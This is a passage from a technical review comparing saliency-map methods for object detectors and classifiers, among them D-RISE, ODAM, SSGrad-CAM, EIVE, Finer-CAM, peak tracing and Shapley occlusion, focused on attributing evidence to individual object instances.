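The results for D-RISE on CrowdHuman are harder to reconcile. The brightest point of its map lay in the right person's box only 1.5% of the time, yet people chose the right person from its maps in 60.7% of cases. Zhao and Chan attribute the poor localisation to the dataset having only one class, which makes class agreement nearly useless for comparing detections. Overlapping boxes probably add to the problem.

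Yamauchi compared the methods on Faster R-CNN and COCO. D-RISE had only 1,000 masks in this test, a fifth of the usual number, which puts it at a disadvantage:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Brightest point in box | Brightness inside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.201 | 0.650 | 38.9% | 12.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.104 | 0.853 | 64.9% | 15.0% |
| D-RISE | 0.154 | 0.781 | 62.4% | 11.9% |
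| ODAM | 0.113 | 0.745 | 91.6% | 73.7% |
| SSGrad-CAM | 0.071 | 0.916 | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.055 | 0.942 | 98.1% | 74.3% |

Grad-CAM++ beat ODAM on both deletion and insertion, although only 15% of its brightness lay in the correct box. Both measures are therefore weak tests of whether a map separates instances. In the insertion test, a map that highlights two teddy bears still reveals the correct one early, and revealing the other too need not lower the score.

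SSGrad-CAM++ improved on SSGrad-CAM in every column of the results table, but Yamauchi didn't test the α weights separately from the removal of negative derivatives. That removal accounted for most of Grad-CAM++'s gain on VGG-16.

### Evidence outside the box

A map for one detection can correctly highlight something outside the detection's box. Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the D-RISE maps for each class and found that the average map for "sink" was bright above the sink. COCO's annotators had left taps out of the sink's box, but the detector had learned to use them.

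They also tested D-RISE on a planted cue by training YOLOv3 on images with a blue dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box, then moving the dot in test images. In one image the detector reported a nonexistent hydrant, and the map correctly highlighted the dot. This is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with a box, because the researchers knew what had caused the error, but they show only a few such images.

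The evidence can also come from another instance. In one of Zhao and Chan's examples, a detector reported a motorcycle at the location of a person fixing a wheel, and it seems to have relied on two motorcycles parked nearby. A leakage measure would penalise a map for highlighting the parked motorcycles.

Zhao and Chan ran into the conflict when they trained a detector to produce similar maps for detections of the same object and different maps for different objects. The leak fell from 56.9% to 51.3% on CrowdHuman, but insertion also fell, from 50.3% to 46.7%, on COCO. They acknowledge a trade-off, since a map confined to one object leaves no room for context. The separated maps did improve detection in crowds. Detectors usually discard one of two heavily overlapping boxes as a duplicate, even though it may mark a different person. Comparing the maps first raised the share of heavily overlapped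 people that FCOS found from 61.6% to 75.1%.

### Search and attention in newer detectors

Some newer detectors mix information from the whole image, or from text, before they output a box. In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that this mixing makes gradients a poor guide to position. Their method divides the image into 100 patches and ranks them by repeatedly picking the patch that most helps the detector find the target when visible and most hinders it when removed.

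On Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, they report insertion scores 23.7% better than D-RISE's on COCO. But the search tries 100 patches, then 99, then 98 and so on, for a total of 5,050 trials, each of which runs the detector twice. *PhaseWin* (2026) notes that the computation needed for this kind of search grows with the square of the number of patches.

Explaining a single detection takes less computation with detectors of the DETR family. They contain a fixed number of "object queries", each of which gathers information from the image grid and outputs one detection. The attention weights show how much each query takes from each grid cell, so they already form one map per detection. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) follows one query through six layers of the detector and combines its attention maps, without gradients or masks.

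On COCO with the original DETR, EIVE took 0.04 seconds per object, ODAM 0.17, D-RISE 18 and Visual Precision Search 63. EIVE's maps had 77% of their brightness inside the correct box, compared with 26% for ODAM's. EIVE's insertion score for the class was 0.229, just below Visual Precision Search's 0.238. On DINO, another DETR-family detector, ODAM's brightest point fell in the correct box 82% of the time, compared with 73% for EIVE's.

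Attention weights show where a query collected information but not how that information changed the score. DETR also mixes the cells with one another before the queries read them, so a query that attends to the left dog's cell may also collect evidence from elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues computed the gradient maps at an earlier layer, before this mixing, so the comparison with ODAM can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the layer.

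### Comparing two classes doesn't separate two dogs

None of these methods can give a plain classifier a separate score for each dog. Changing the target to a combination of class scores doesn't help either, as Finer-CAM shows. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, explain the difference between the score for the target class c and the score for a similar class d:

$$Y=S^c-\gamma S^d,\qquad w_k=w^c_k-\gamma\,w^d_k$$

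The second equation gives the new Grad-CAM weights, and γ, which defaults to 0.6, sets the strength of the comparison. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are blue birds that differ mainly in their wings. Grad-CAM highlights the blue body for either class. Subtracting dims the features the two species share, so the wings stand out.

On a dataset of 525 bird species, hiding the 5% of pixels brightest in the saliency map lowered the correct class's probability, relative to that of the most similar class, by 0.192 with Finer-CAM and 0.174 with Grad-CAM. Finer-CAM was likely to score better because it uses the same comparison between classes as this measure.

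This explains more precisely why the model predicted the species, but two grosbeaks side by side share both scores. Their wings therefore get the same weights, and the map highlights the wings of both birds.

### Tracing the peaks of a class map

Each cell of a classifier's class map has its own value. If each dog produces its own peak in the map, the value at that peak can serve as the dog's score. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2018) trace each peak back to the image separately in *Weakly Supervised Instance Segmentation using Class Peak Response*.

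They first change the training so that the map has clearer peaks. GAP averages all the cells of the class map, whereas their network averages only the N local maxima:

$$S^c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}M^c_{i_n j_n}$$

Here $M^c$ is the class map and $(i_n, j_n)$ is the position of the n-th peak. The training signal reaches only the peaks, so the many background cells don't dominate what the network learns.

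The method traces a peak by following a random walk back through the layers. At each step, the chance of moving to an input is proportional to the input's value times its weight, and inputs with negative weights are never chosen. If a cell has inputs of 3 and 1 with weights of 1 and 2, the products are 3 and 2, so the chances are 60% and 40%. The map for one peak shows how likely the walk is to arrive at each position.

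Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC 2012. On average, 78% of a peak map's brightness lay inside one object in photographs with a single object, and 67% in photographs with two to five. They matched each map to whichever object of the class it fitted best, so the figures measure how well a map stays on one object, not whether every object had a peak.

The special training helped but wasn't essential. A peak map counted as correct if more than half its brightness lay in one object, and average precision was 64.0% with the special training and 55.7% with ordinary GAP. Someone who wants to explain an existing classifier can therefore trace its peaks without retraining it, with some loss of quality.

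Peaks don't always match dogs one to one, though. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method sometimes mistakes parts of one object for several objects. The coarse grid causes the opposite error when the cells of two dogs merge into one bright patch. The patch has a single peak, and tracing it back can't assign that peak to both dogs.

### Covering one dog at a time

The remaining option is to change the photograph. Someone outlines each dog, covers one, runs the classifier again and records the change in the "dog" score. Suppose the four possible photographs give these scores:

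| Visible | "Dog" score |
|---|---|
| Both dogs | 10.0 |
| Left dog only | 9.6 |
| Right dog only | 9.0 |
| Neither dog | 2.0 |

Covering the right dog lowers the score by only 0.4 and covering the left one lowers it by 1.0, but covering both lowers it by 8.0. Either dog alone is nearly enough to keep the score high, so covering one at a time makes each look almost irrelevant.

When both dogs are hidden, revealing the left one adds 7.6 and revealing the right one adds 7.0, so the small falls don't mean the classifier ignored either dog.

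Averaging a dog's effect when it comes first and when it comes last gives a fair division of the 8.0 points:

$$\text{left}=\frac{7.6+1.0}{2}=4.3,\qquad \text{right}=\frac{7.0+0.4}{2}=3.7$$

These are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The number of photographs doubles with each extra dog, from 8 for three dogs to 1,024 for ten.

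A grey patch can distort the result, as in Karjauv's spider photograph. When two dogs overlap, a patch over one also hides part of the other. Filling the gap with realistic background avoids the grey patch, but an image generator has to make up what was behind the dog.

Covering the other instances can also produce a heatmap for just one. If the right dog is covered, the "dog" score depends on the left dog and the background, so an ordinary Grad-CAM map of the altered photograph has no second dog to highlight. This map shows what the classifier uses when the left dog is alone, which may differ from what it used when both dogs were visible.
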